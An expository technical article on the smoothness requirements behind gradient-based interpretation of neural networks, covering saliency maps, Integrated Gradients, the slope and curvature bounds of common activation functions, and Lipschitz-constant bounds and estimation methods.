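# Smoothness requirements for gradient-based interpretation of neural networks

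## What an input gradient tells you, and three kinds of smoothness

Gradient-based interpretation methods explain a neural network's output by measuring how fast that output changes as each input changes, and they rank the inputs by the size of that effect. A doctor could use such a method to see which part of a scan led a network to predict a disease, and an engineer could use it to find inputs the network can do without. Because these methods rely on derivatives, their results depend on how smooth the network is. "Smooth" has at least three meanings here, and a network can be smooth in one sense but not in another.

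### Networks, gradients and saliency maps

A feedforward network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function, which is a nonlinear function of one number. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, a software package for analysing such networks, express this in essence as

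y_k = φ(z_k), with z_k = Σ_j w_kj y_j + b_k

Here y_j is the output of unit j in the previous layer, w_kj is the weight on the connection, b_k is the bias and φ is the activation function. One common choice of φ is tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards −1 and 1. Another is ReLU, max(0, x), which has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope changes abruptly, so it has no derivative there.

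The partial derivative of an output f with respect to an input x_i is the rate at which f changes when x_i moves and the other inputs stay fixed. The vector of all these partial derivatives is the input gradient, ∇f(x). The chain rule builds it from weights and activation slopes. For a network with one hidden layer,

∂f/∂x_i = o′ Σ_j w_j φ′(z_j) v_ji

where v_ji is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, w_j is the weight from that unit to the output, and o′ is the activation slope at the output unit. Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, gives this formula and points out that the weights of a trained network stay constant across inputs while the slopes change. Any variation in the gradient from one input to the next therefore comes from the activation slopes. Each further layer adds another set of weights and slopes to the product,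 and backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves for training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass.

A saliency map displays the input gradient, or a score computed from it, over the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) define the map's value at each pixel as the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. For a colour image, they use the largest such value across the colour channels.

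Derivatives depend on units. Measuring a length in metres instead of millimetres multiplies the derivative by 1,000, so Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs before comparing their derivatives.

### From sensitivity analysis to saliency maps

Researchers computed input gradients long before networks became deep. Hashem (1992), in *Sensitivity analysis for feedforward artificial neural networks with differentiable activation functions*, derived first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs. The smoothness condition, stated in the title, is that the activation functions are differentiable.

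Zurada worked with Aleksander Malinowski and Ian Cloete on pruning useless inputs. In one test, they trained a network with four inputs and six hidden units on 81 examples in which the fourth input had no bearing on either output. The gradients for that input, averaged over the training set, were small, and a network retrained without it reached the same accuracy. When they instead deleted an input that mattered, the error stayed near 0.25, against a target of 0.001. Weak effects were harder to detect. In a larger test with 20 inputs, two inputs with a small influence ranked below some that had none.

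Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity analysis of multilayer neural networks*, used derivatives to locate decision boundaries and to choose informative training examples. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) had already used the phrase "saliency map" with another meaning in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*. They trained tanh networks on brain scans and mapped how much removing each point of the scan would increase the training error.

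*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter et al., 2009) explains a single prediction with an "explanation vector", the gradient of the predicted class probability at that data point. In a test on 6,512 chemical compounds, nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top of 142 features by average gradient. Epoxides, one of those substructures, generally make a compound mutagenic but are known not to do so in steroids, and for steroids the epoxide gradient was close to zero.

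Baehrens and colleagues explicitly assume that the class probability is differentiable over the entire input space. None of their classifiers was a neural network, and some did not output probabilities. For those, they fitted a smooth probability model to the classifier's labels and differentiated that model instead. The fitted model is an early example of a surrogate, a smoother function whose gradient is used in place of the original model's. On handwritten digits, the surrogate and the classifier disagreed on only 2% of test examples, but agreement on labels does not guarantee that their gradients are similar.

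Large image classifiers switched to ReLU activations from 2012 onwards. Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to a network of this type, trained on 1.2 million images. Their backward pass multiplies by 1 where a ReLU unit's input is positive and by 0 elsewhere. They call the result a "sub-gradient", the usual term for a slope used at a point where no derivative exists. They also entered a contest for locating objects in images, using the maps to draw the boxes, although their network had never trained on object positions. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had that training. This is decent evidence that the maps highlight the right area of an image, but much weaker evidence that the slopes describe how the network would respond to a change in its input.

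### The gradient as a local approximation

An input gradient describes small changes. Near an input x, a differentiable network behaves roughly like a linear function:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · d

where d is the change in the input. Simonyan and colleagues justify their map in this way. In a linear model the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters, and the gradient supplies the weights of a linear model that matches the network close to x. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, likewise describe saliency as the first-order coefficient of a Taylor expansion. The explanation is only as good as the approximation, so what matters is how far from x the approximation holds.

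Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives. Pizarroso and colleagues go too far when they write that if a network predicts the output precisely enough, its derivatives will be the same whatever its structure or training conditions. Adding the ripple 0.01 sin(1000x) to a function changes its values by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by as much as 10. Two networks could differ by such a ripple, predict almost equally well, and produce quite different saliency maps. Ruling out the ripple requires an assumption about how fast the slope can change.

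### Lipschitz, differentiable, Lipschitz gradient

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. This property limits how steep the function can be. It does not require a derivative at every point, although by a classical result, Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has one at almost every point: the exceptions have zero total volume.

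A function f is differentiable at x if there is a vector g, called the gradient, for which the error of the linear approximation, f(x + d) − f(x) − g · d, shrinks faster than ‖d‖ as d goes to zero. Having partial derivatives is a weaker condition. For example, both partial derivatives of min(|x1|, |x2|) are zero at the origin, but the function rises at a steady rate along the diagonal away from the origin, so the vector of partial derivatives does not correctly approximate nearby values.

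A function f has a Lipschitz gradient if it is differentiable everywhere and there is a number M such that, for every pair of inputs,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ M ‖x − y‖

Where f has second derivatives, M limits the size of the Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives, which measures curvature. Sarpong and Commey list a requirement of the same form, "Lipschitz stability", among the properties one might ask of any explanation method. The two requirements are identical when the explanation is the input gradient.

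The three properties give different guarantees about the linear approximation. With a Lipschitz gradient, the error for a step d is at most (M/2)‖d‖². This is because, after a fraction t of the straight path from x to x + d, the gradient has changed by at most M t ‖d‖, and adding up the resulting errors over the whole step gives the bound. If M is 2, a step of length 0.1 produces an error of at most 0.01. Differentiability alone guarantees that the approximation is good for small enough steps, but not how small they must be. If f is Lipschitz and has a gradient at x, the error can be as large as 2L‖d‖, which is twice the maximum error from predicting no change.

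Functions of one variable show that the properties really are separate.

| Function | Lipschitz | Differentiable | Lipschitz gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | Yes, with L = 1 | No, kink at 0 | No, slope jumps from −1 to 1 |
| x² | No, slope 2x has no limit | Yes | Yes, with M = 2 |
| x² sin(1/x), set to 0 at x = 0 | Yes | Yes | No, slope keeps oscillating near 0 |
| tanh x | Yes | Yes | Yes |

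The absolute value function, for example, has derivative 1 at x = 0.01. For a step of −1, the linear approximation gives −0.99, but the true value is 0.99. The step crosses the kink at 0, which makes the error 1.98, almost the largest that the Lipschitz property allows.

For x² the error is exactly d² at every starting point, so the gradient is reliable locally even though the function gets steeper without limit. The lack of a Lipschitz property also matters less in practice, because pixel values and most other real inputs have a limited range, and x² is Lipschitz with constant 2R for x between −R and R. In general, a function with a Lipschitz gradient is Lipschitz on any bounded range of inputs. The converse is false, since the absolute value function is Lipschitz but its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.

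### A running example

The smallest useful case with two inputs is the maximum,

F(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Its smooth version replaces ReLU with softplus with parameter beta, ln(1 + exp(βx))/β, a curve without kinks that approaches ReLU as β grows:

F_β(x1, x2) = x2 + ln(1 + exp(β(x1 − x2)))/β

Both functions are small neural networks. Three hidden ReLU units and a weighted sum compute F exactly, because x2 = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). Softplus satisfies the same identity, so the same weights with softplus units compute F_β. F is Lipschitz but has a kink along the line x1 = x2, where its gradient jumps, while F_β has all three properties.

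### Integrated Gradients

Even an exact gradient at x can miss a change in the function further away. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the function is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and a saliency score attributes none of the rise to x. Baehrens and colleagues found a related problem at points where the class probability peaks, and suggested looking at the Hessian there. This doesn't help in a completely flat region, because the Hessian is also zero.

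The answer of Sundararajan and colleagues is Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to x and multiplies by the difference between the two:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice, implementations replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the difference between input and baseline, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

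That agreement is a general property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. By the chain rule, the output's rate of change with respect to α is the sum over inputs of each partial derivative times (x_i − x′_i). Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, and splitting the integral by input gives the attributions.

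Completeness holds if the function is Lipschitz and differentiable at almost every point of the integration path; its gradient need not be Lipschitz. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the function be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, and note that networks of ReLU, sigmoid and pooling units qualify. This condition is slightly too weak. The Cantor function is continuous and rises from 0 to 1 with slope zero almost everywhere, so its Integrated Gradients would sum to 0 instead of 1. Requiring the function to be Lipschitz rules out such cases, but the derivatives must also exist along the path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) therefore states the differentiability requirement for almost every point of the path.

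Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f(x1, x2) = x1 x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input receives 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both sets of attributions are complete, but they explain the same prediction relative to different baselines.

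Averaging along a line also makes the method less sensitive than the raw gradient to the choice between ReLU and a smooth substitute. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that networks with ReLU and max functions have the same attributions as their softplus approximations. But in the running example, the two sets of attributions can differ at any finite β and match exactly only in the limit of large β.

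## Activation functions compared by slope and curvature

Because only the activation slopes vary from one input to the next, two numbers summarise how an activation function φ affects the gradient: the largest absolute values of its slope φ′ and of its second derivative φ″. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) call the second number "curvature" in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*.

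Both numbers correspond to properties from the previous section. The largest absolute slope is the Lipschitz constant because, by the mean value theorem, the average slope of a differentiable function between two points equals its slope somewhere in between. By the same argument applied to φ′, the largest absolute second derivative is the constant M of the Lipschitz gradient property. This holds even if the second derivative doesn't exist at a few isolated points, as long as φ′ is continuous there.

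| Activation | Differentiable everywhere | Largest absolute slope | Largest absolute second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh x | Yes | 1, at x = 0 | 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770, at x ≈ ±0.66 |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)) | Yes | 1/4, at x = 0 | √3/18 ≈ 0.096, at x ≈ ±1.32 |
| Softplus with parameter beta | Yes | 1, approached for large x | β/4, at x = 0 |
| ReLU, max(0, x) | No, kink at 0 | 1 | 0 away from the kink, none at 0 |
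| Leaky ReLU, max(ax, x) with 0 < a < 1 | No, kink at 0 | 1 | 0 away from the kink, none at 0 |
| ELU: x above 0, exp(x) − 1 below | Yes | 1 | 1, approached from below 0; none at 0 |
| GELU, x times the normal distribution function | Yes | about 1.129, at x = √2 | √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, at x = 0 |
| SiLU, x times the sigmoid of x | Yes | about 1.100, at x ≈ 2.40 | 1/2, at x = 0 |
| Squared ReLU, max(0, x)² | Yes | No limit | 2 above 0, none at 0 |
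| JumpReLU: x above a threshold θ > 0, otherwise 0 | No, jumps at θ | 1 away from the jump, but not Lipschitz | 0 away from the jump, none at θ |

The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the slope bounds for tanh, sigmoid, softplus, GELU and SiLU and confirms them numerically, partly because earlier work contained errors. One widely used paper gave the sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of 1, four times the true value. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) derives the second-derivative values for tanh, sigmoid, softplus and GELU. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) gives those for SiLU and for softplus at any beta.

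ELU is not twice differentiable at zero, though Yu and colleagues list it among the twice-differentiable activations. Its second derivative is close to 1 just below zero and equal to 0 above. Its gradient is still Lipschitz because its slope does not jump, provided the factor in front of the exponential part is exactly 1. SELU, a rescaled version also on their list, uses a different factor, so its slope drops from about 1.76 to 1.05 at zero.

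### Deriving the constants

Write t for tanh x, which equals sinh x / cosh x. The quotient rule gives

t′ = (cosh² x − sinh² x) / cosh² x = 1 − t²

Since t lies between −1 and 1, this slope is always positive and never exceeds 1. It equals 1 only where t = 0, which is at x = 0. Differentiating again with the chain rule gives

t″ = −2t t′ = −2t(1 − t²)

To find the largest absolute value, it is enough to maximise 2t − 2t³ over positive t. The derivative with respect to t is 2 − 6t², which is zero at t = 1/√3, where the expression equals 2 × (1/√3) × (2/3) = 4/(3√3), or about 0.770. This occurs at x ≈ 0.66 and, by symmetry, at x ≈ −0.66. The slope of tanh is largest at zero but changes fastest at these two points.

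The sigmoid needs no separate derivation because it is a rescaled tanh: sigmoid(x) = (1 + tanh(x/2))/2. Halving the input halves the slope and quarters the second derivative, and halving the output halves both again. The sigmoid's slope bound is therefore 0.25, 1/4 of tanh's, and its curvature bound is 0.096, 1/8 of tanh's. These smaller bounds do not make sigmoid networks any smoother than tanh networks, because smoothness also depends on the weights. Doubling the weights into and out of every sigmoid unit, and adjusting the biases, gives the same function as a tanh network with the original weights.

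GELU and SiLU, often described as smooth versions of ReLU, have a slightly larger maximum slope than ReLU. Both lie below the line y = x for positive x and approach it as x grows, so their slope must exceed 1 somewhere. For GELU, the second derivative is g(x)(2 − x²), where g is the standard normal density, so the slope peaks at x = √2, where it is about 1.129. For negative x, the slope falls to about −0.129 before it returns to zero.

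### What ReLU lacks

Softplus isolates the difference between ReLU and a smooth activation because a single parameter, β, controls how closely it follows ReLU. Its derivative is the sigmoid of βx, which lies between 0 and 1 for every β. Its second derivative is βs(1 − s), where s is that sigmoid value, and peaks at β/4 when s = 1/2.

| β | Slope bound | Largest second derivative | Largest gap between softplus and ReLU | Width over which the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 |
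|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 0.0069 | 0.044 |

As β grows, the outputs of the two functions become almost identical and the slope bound stays at 1, but the curvature bound goes to infinity because the slope still rises from 0 to 1 over an ever narrower range.

No other smooth substitute for ReLU can avoid this. Suppose that g has a Lipschitz gradient with constant M and stays within ε of ReLU everywhere. For any step d, the quantity g(d) + g(−d) − 2g(0) is at most Md². For ReLU the same quantity equals d, and replacing ReLU with g changes it by at most 4ε. Hence Md² ≥ d − 4ε, and choosing d = 8ε gives

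M ≥ 1/(16ε)

An approximation of ReLU accurate to 0.01 must have a curvature bound of at least 6.25. Softplus reaches that accuracy at β ≈ 69, with a curvature bound of about 17. A better-designed curve could reduce the curvature somewhat, but halving the error always doubles the minimum bound.

ReLU is the limit of this process. Its slopes at −h and h differ by 1 however small h is, so no finite M can satisfy the Lipschitz gradient condition. The whole change in slope happens at 0, where the second derivative does not exist, so having a second derivative of zero everywhere else does not make the gradient Lipschitz.

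Singla and colleagues use the difference between leaky ReLU's two slopes, 1 − a, as its "approximate" curvature. This difference is a sensible measure of how much the gradient can jump at the kink, but it is not comparable to a second derivative, which measures change in slope per unit of input. When a = 0.9, the jump is only 0.1, but the gradient, like ReLU's, is not Lipschitz.

### Lipschitz is not the same as differentiable

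ReLU and tanh both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a guarantee that uses only this constant holds equally for both. For example, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, bound a network's output over a region of inputs. Their basic bound adds the Lipschitz constant times the region's radius to the output at the centre, and it applies to ReLU networks. Their more precise bound starts from the gradient at a point and allows for curvature, so it requires twice continuously differentiable activations such as tanh.

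Squaring ReLU makes it differentiable everywhere, but the result has unbounded slope and therefore no global Lipschitz constant. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks on Hadamard Manifolds* (2026) notes that ReLU is the derivative of half of squared ReLU, so the slope of squared ReLU is 2x for positive x. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) classifies powers of ReLU as locally but not globally Lipschitz.

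A function can be differentiable everywhere and still have an unbounded slope near a point. One example is x² sin(1/x²), set to 0 at x = 0, whose slope swings between ever larger positive and negative values as x approaches 0. Squared ReLU has a continuous derivative, so its slope is bounded near every point.

JumpReLU has a slope of at most 1 wherever its derivative exists, but it isn't Lipschitz because it jumps at its threshold. With a threshold of 1, the output is 0 at x = 1 and slightly more than 1 just above it. The derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, and neither value reflects the jump. Integrated Gradients also leaves out the jump. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average slope is 1/2, which gives an attribution of 1, but the output rises by 2. The difference is the height of the jump. This can't happen with ReLU because it is continuous at its kink.

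### Saturation

Tanh does well on the measures in the table: it is differentiable everywhere and has small bounds on both slope and curvature. However, it saturates far from zero, where the curve is almost flat, so its derivative is close to zero even when the input has had a large effect on the output.

The function tanh(x) equals 0.99991 at x = 5 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, so moving from the baseline to the input changes the output by almost exactly 1. The derivative at x = 5 is 1 − 0.99991², or about 0.00018. Multiplying this by the distance to the baseline, 5, gives 0.0009, about a thousandth of the actual change.

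The derivative correctly describes small changes, since moving x from 5 to 5.1 has almost no effect. It does not measure how much the input contributed, even when the gradient is Lipschitz. With M = 0.77, the error bound (M/2)d² keeps the linear approximation accurate to 0.01 for steps up to 0.16. For the step of 5 back to the baseline, the bound is 9.6, far more than the entire range of tanh.

Saturation can also change which input looks most important. Consider

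f(x1, x2) = tanh(x1) + 0.1 x2

at the input (5, 1), again with a baseline of zero. The first input raises the output by 1 and the second by 0.1. The input gradient, however, is (0.00018, 0.1), so a saliency map ranks the second input about 550 times higher than the first.

The effect of saturation depends on where in the network it occurs. In the formula for a network with one hidden layer, the slope o′ of the output unit multiplies the derivative for every input. If the output is a probability p from a sigmoid, this slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. A confident prediction therefore has a much fainter saliency map, but the ranking of the inputs stays the same. Differentiating the score before the final sigmoid removes the effect. Saturated hidden units are harder to deal with because each one suppresses only the inputs that act through it, which distorts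 the ranking.

Saturation also occurs in functions that are not S-shaped. ReLU is flat for negative inputs, and softplus, ELU, GELU and SiLU flatten out on that side. Tanh and the sigmoid flatten on both sides, while leaky ReLU with a > 0 does not flatten. A smooth curve still has a non-zero slope almost everywhere, but a slope of 0.00018 is little more useful in a saliency map than a slope of zero.

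### How Integrated Gradients handles flat regions

Integrated Gradients solves the problem by also measuring the slope where the function is steep. On the line from 0 to 5, tanh makes half of its rise before x = 0.55 and 90% of it before x = 1.47. The average slope over the line is 0.19998, and multiplying it by 5 gives 0.99991, the exact change in the output. In the example with two inputs, the attributions are 0.99991 and 0.1, which rank the inputs correctly.

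These figures assume an exact integral. In practice, the sum over points on the line can miss the steep part. With 20 equal steps and the slope measured at the end of each, the attribution for tanh(x) at x = 5 is 0.87 instead of 1. If the unit has a weight of 10, the function becomes tanh(10x), and the same 20 steps give 0.07. Using 300 steps gives 0.92. A user can detect the error by checking whether the attributions add up to the change in the output.

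Long flat stretches of the path do not reduce the exact total attribution, because completeness ensures that the steep stretches make up for them. This answers part of a criticism that Sarpong and Commey report, that flat stretches dilute the attributions of important inputs. The numerical sum can still be inaccurate, and the total can still be divided poorly among several inputs. One remedy is Guided Integrated Gradients, which replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the model's gradients. The attributions still add up to the correct total, but two inputs with identical roles may no longer receive equal shares.

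Researchers face the same choice when they trace a particular behaviour of a language model to its internal connections. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) averages gradients along a straight line between a corrupted input and the original, because a fully activated neuron can matter a great deal even when its gradient is near zero. *EAP-GP* (2025) argues that a line chosen without regard to the model can also run through saturated regions, so it uses the gradient to choose each step of the path.

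Averaging gradients along a path misses an input's influence if the whole path lies in a flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the example ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) at the point (0, 0), where the gradient is zero and Integrated Gradients also gives zero for any baseline on the flat side of the kink. The paper presents this as a failure, since both inputs affect the output elsewhere. That is too harsh, because Integrated Gradients is meant to divide up a change in the output, and here the output is the same at the baseline and the input. But neither method shows what could change the prediction. The output stays at zero until the input has moved at least 1.41 units, the distance from (0, 0) to the kink.

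### Why saturation made deep networks hard to train

Training adjusts each weight according to the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. By the chain rule, this derivative contains one activation slope for every layer between the weight and the output. When the slopes are below 1, their product shrinks quickly with depth, a problem called vanishing gradients.

The slope of tanh at an input of 1 is 0.42. Ten such slopes multiply to about 0.00017, so weights ten layers from the output barely change during training. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so ten of its slopes multiply to at most about one millionth. Larger weights can offset some of this shrinkage, but they also tend to push the units' inputs further from zero, where the slopes are smaller.

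An active ReLU unit has slope 1, so it does not shrink the gradient passing through it. Yu and colleagues attribute much of ReLU's impact on deep learning to this easing of vanishing gradients. Residual connections also ease the problem, but they change the layers instead of the activation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + φ(x) and has slope 1 + φ′(x), which stays close to 1 when φ saturates. Luo and colleagues note that such connections made it possible to train much deeper networks.

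A ReLU unit whose input is negative for every training example has slope 0 each time, so its incoming weights receive no gradient and it may never recover. Leaky ReLU was a response to these "dead" units, with a small slope below zero that lets some gradient through. Like ReLU, it has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a kink at zero.

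## How finite weights make a network Lipschitz

A feedforward network is Lipschitz if its activations have bounded slope and its weights are finite, as they are in a trained network. The weights matter because they rescale the signal between activations, so bounding the slope of each activation is not enough to bound the slope of the network. The proof also gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but it is often far too large.

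### The proof

A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is the matrix of weights and b is the vector of biases. For two inputs x and y the biases cancel, so the outputs differ by W(x − y). The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector:

‖W‖ = the maximum of ‖Wv‖ over all vectors v of length 1

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. This norm is finite when the weights are finite, because it never exceeds the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The same argument covers convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, because they are also linear.

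An activation layer applies φ to each unit separately. If s is the largest slope of φ, no unit's output changes by more than s times the change in its input. Squaring these changes and adding them over the units shows that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most s.

Lipschitz constants multiply when one function follows another. If g has constant L_g and h has constant L_h, then

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(y))‖ ≤ L_h ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L_h L_g ‖x − y‖

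Repeating this step through a network with K weight matrices and an activation layer between each pair gives

L ≤ s^(K−1) ‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖ ⋯ ‖W_K‖

For tanh, ReLU and softplus, the activation's Lipschitz constant s is 1, so the bound is the product of the spectral norms. For GELU, s is about 1.129, which multiplies the bound by about 3.4 over ten activation layers.

The proof needs only a bound on the change in an activation's output divided by the change in its input, and doesn't use a derivative. For ReLU, this ratio is at most 1 even when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the kink, so ReLU networks are Lipschitz too.

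*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) uses this proof for an explanation method that does not rely on gradients. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would reverse a decision, such as a higher salary on a rejected loan application. The paper's algorithm looks for a whole region of such changes, and it finishes in a finite number of steps if the classifier is Lipschitz and the inputs are bounded. ReLU networks are already Lipschitz, but the output of a decision tree jumps, so the paper replaces each tree with a Lipschitz function that assigns the same classes except on the boundaries between the tree's leaves.

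Other common layers also have finite Lipschitz constants. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each patch of an image. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) shows that its constant is √n, where n is the largest number of patches that share one input. If 3×3 patches start two pixels apart, up to four of them share a pixel and the constant is 2. Adding a residual connection to a layer raises its constant by at most 1. The argument from finite weights fails for attention and gated layers because they multiply input-dependent signals together.

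### Why the bound can be too large

Take a network with two inputs, first-layer weights diag(2, 1), tanh activations and output weights (0, 1). The first layer doubles x1 and leaves x2 unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. The output weights have norm 1, and the product bound is 2. But the network computes

0 × tanh(2x1) + 1 × tanh(x2) = tanh(x2)

which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first layer stretches its input most along x1, and the output weights ignore the unit that carries x1. Multiplying the norms is exact only if each layer's most stretched direction lines up with the next layer's. Changing the weight of 2 to 1,000 would raise the bound to 1,000 without changing the function at all.

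The ReLU network for the maximum of two inputs has a further source of error. It computes

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Its first weight matrix has norm 1.85 and its output weights have norm 1.73, so the product bound is 3.20. The gradient of F is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the true constant is 1. Part of the excess comes from the last two units, which receive x2 and −x2 and so are never active together. If both could be active, the gradient could reach (0, 2). A method that treats the units as switching on and off independently can therefore lower the bound from 3.20 to 2, but no further.

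The softplus version F_β has the same weights, so its product bound is also 3.20, and its true constant is also 1 for every β.

### Finite does not mean small

Ten layers with spectral norm 2 have a product bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and some networks reach it. A chain of ten ReLU units, each with weight 2 and no bias, computes 1,024x for positive x. A chain of ten tanh units with the same weights also has slope 1,024 at zero, even though its output stays between −1 and 1. In a deep network, the bound can be large even when each norm is only slightly above 1. For 100 layers of norm 1.1, the bound is about 13,800.

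Training can also raise the bound. In a mathematical model of training that Luo and colleagues describe, the random noise from small batches of data adds a non-negative term to the growth of each layer's norm.

Whether a Lipschitz constant is large depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying every class score by 10 multiplies the constant by 10, but the class with the highest score stays the same. The constant is therefore informative only when compared with the score differences that determine the predicted class.

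### What the constant guarantees for an explanation

Where the gradient exists, its length is at most L, because a small step along the gradient changes the output at a rate equal to that length, and this rate cannot exceed L. Each entry of the input gradient, and so each pixel value in a saliency map, is therefore at most L in absolute value. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average of gradient entries by the input's difference from its baseline, so the attribution to input i is at most L times |x_i − x′_i| in absolute value.

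If a network has Lipschitz constant L, a change of length d in the input moves the output by at most L times d. With L = 1, a change of length 0.001 moves the output by at most 0.001, but with L = 1,024 it can move the output by about 1.

The Lipschitz constant L does not limit how quickly the gradient can change, and the stability of an explanation depends on that rate. For example, the gradient of F jumps at the kink even though L is only 1.

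### Estimating the constant

Power iteration is an easy way to estimate the spectral norm of one layer. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that W stretches most. For diag(2, 1), starting from a vector with equal entries, the stretch is 1.58 at first, 1.955 after one round and 1.997 after two. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value slightly too small to be a strict upper bound.

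The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is much harder to find. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with two layers. In a ReLU network, the constant is the largest gradient length over all the combinations of active and inactive units that occur, which is hard to compute because 100 units have about 10³⁰ conceivable combinations. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that even approximating it is hard.

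Scaman and Virmaux offer two estimates that take less computation. AutoLip extends the product bound to any function that software can differentiate automatically, and for an ordinary feedforward network it is the product of the norms. SeqLip also accounts for how closely the directions of neighbouring layers align. If these directions were random and independent, each join between wide layers would reduce the bound by a factor of about π, or about 30,000 in total for ten layers. Real layers are not independent, and the largest improvement Scaman and Virmaux report is a factor of 8. On larger networks, SeqLip relies on an approximate search, so its result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

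Estimates for image classifiers remained enormous. Avant and Morgansen got 174 million when they ran SeqLip on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Scaman and Virmaux left open whether such estimates are close to the true Lipschitz constants.

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks with random weights drawn as they commonly are before training. With one hidden layer and d inputs, the true constant is about √d, up to a fixed factor, regardless of the number of hidden units N. The bound from the product of the norms grows like √N when N is larger than d, so it gets looser as the layer widens. The question is still open for deep networks, where the upper bound on the average constant contains a factor of (2√2)^K for K hidden layers, about 33,000 for ten of them, that the lower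 bound lacks. Trained networks need separate study because training changes the weights.

### Semidefinite bounds

A more accurate method, LipSDP, comes from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). It considers all the layers together. Suppose that the input to a unit changes by Δz between two network inputs and that the unit's output changes by Δy. If the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, as it does for tanh and ReLU, then

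Δy (Δz − Δy) ≥ 0

LipSDP gives each unit's inequality a non-negative weight and computes the smallest L that follows from the weighted sum. This is a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time.

The network that computes tanh(x2) shows how this works. Here Δz equals Δx2, the change in the second input, and simple algebra gives

(Δx2)² − (Δy)² = 2Δy(Δx2 − Δy) + (Δx2 − Δy)²

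Both terms on the right are non-negative, so the output changes by no more than x2 does. This gives a bound of 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant, whereas the product of the norms gave 2. For F, however, LipSDP cannot give a bound below 2, because its inequalities apply to each unit separately and do not rule out the case in which the units receiving x2 and −x2 are both active.

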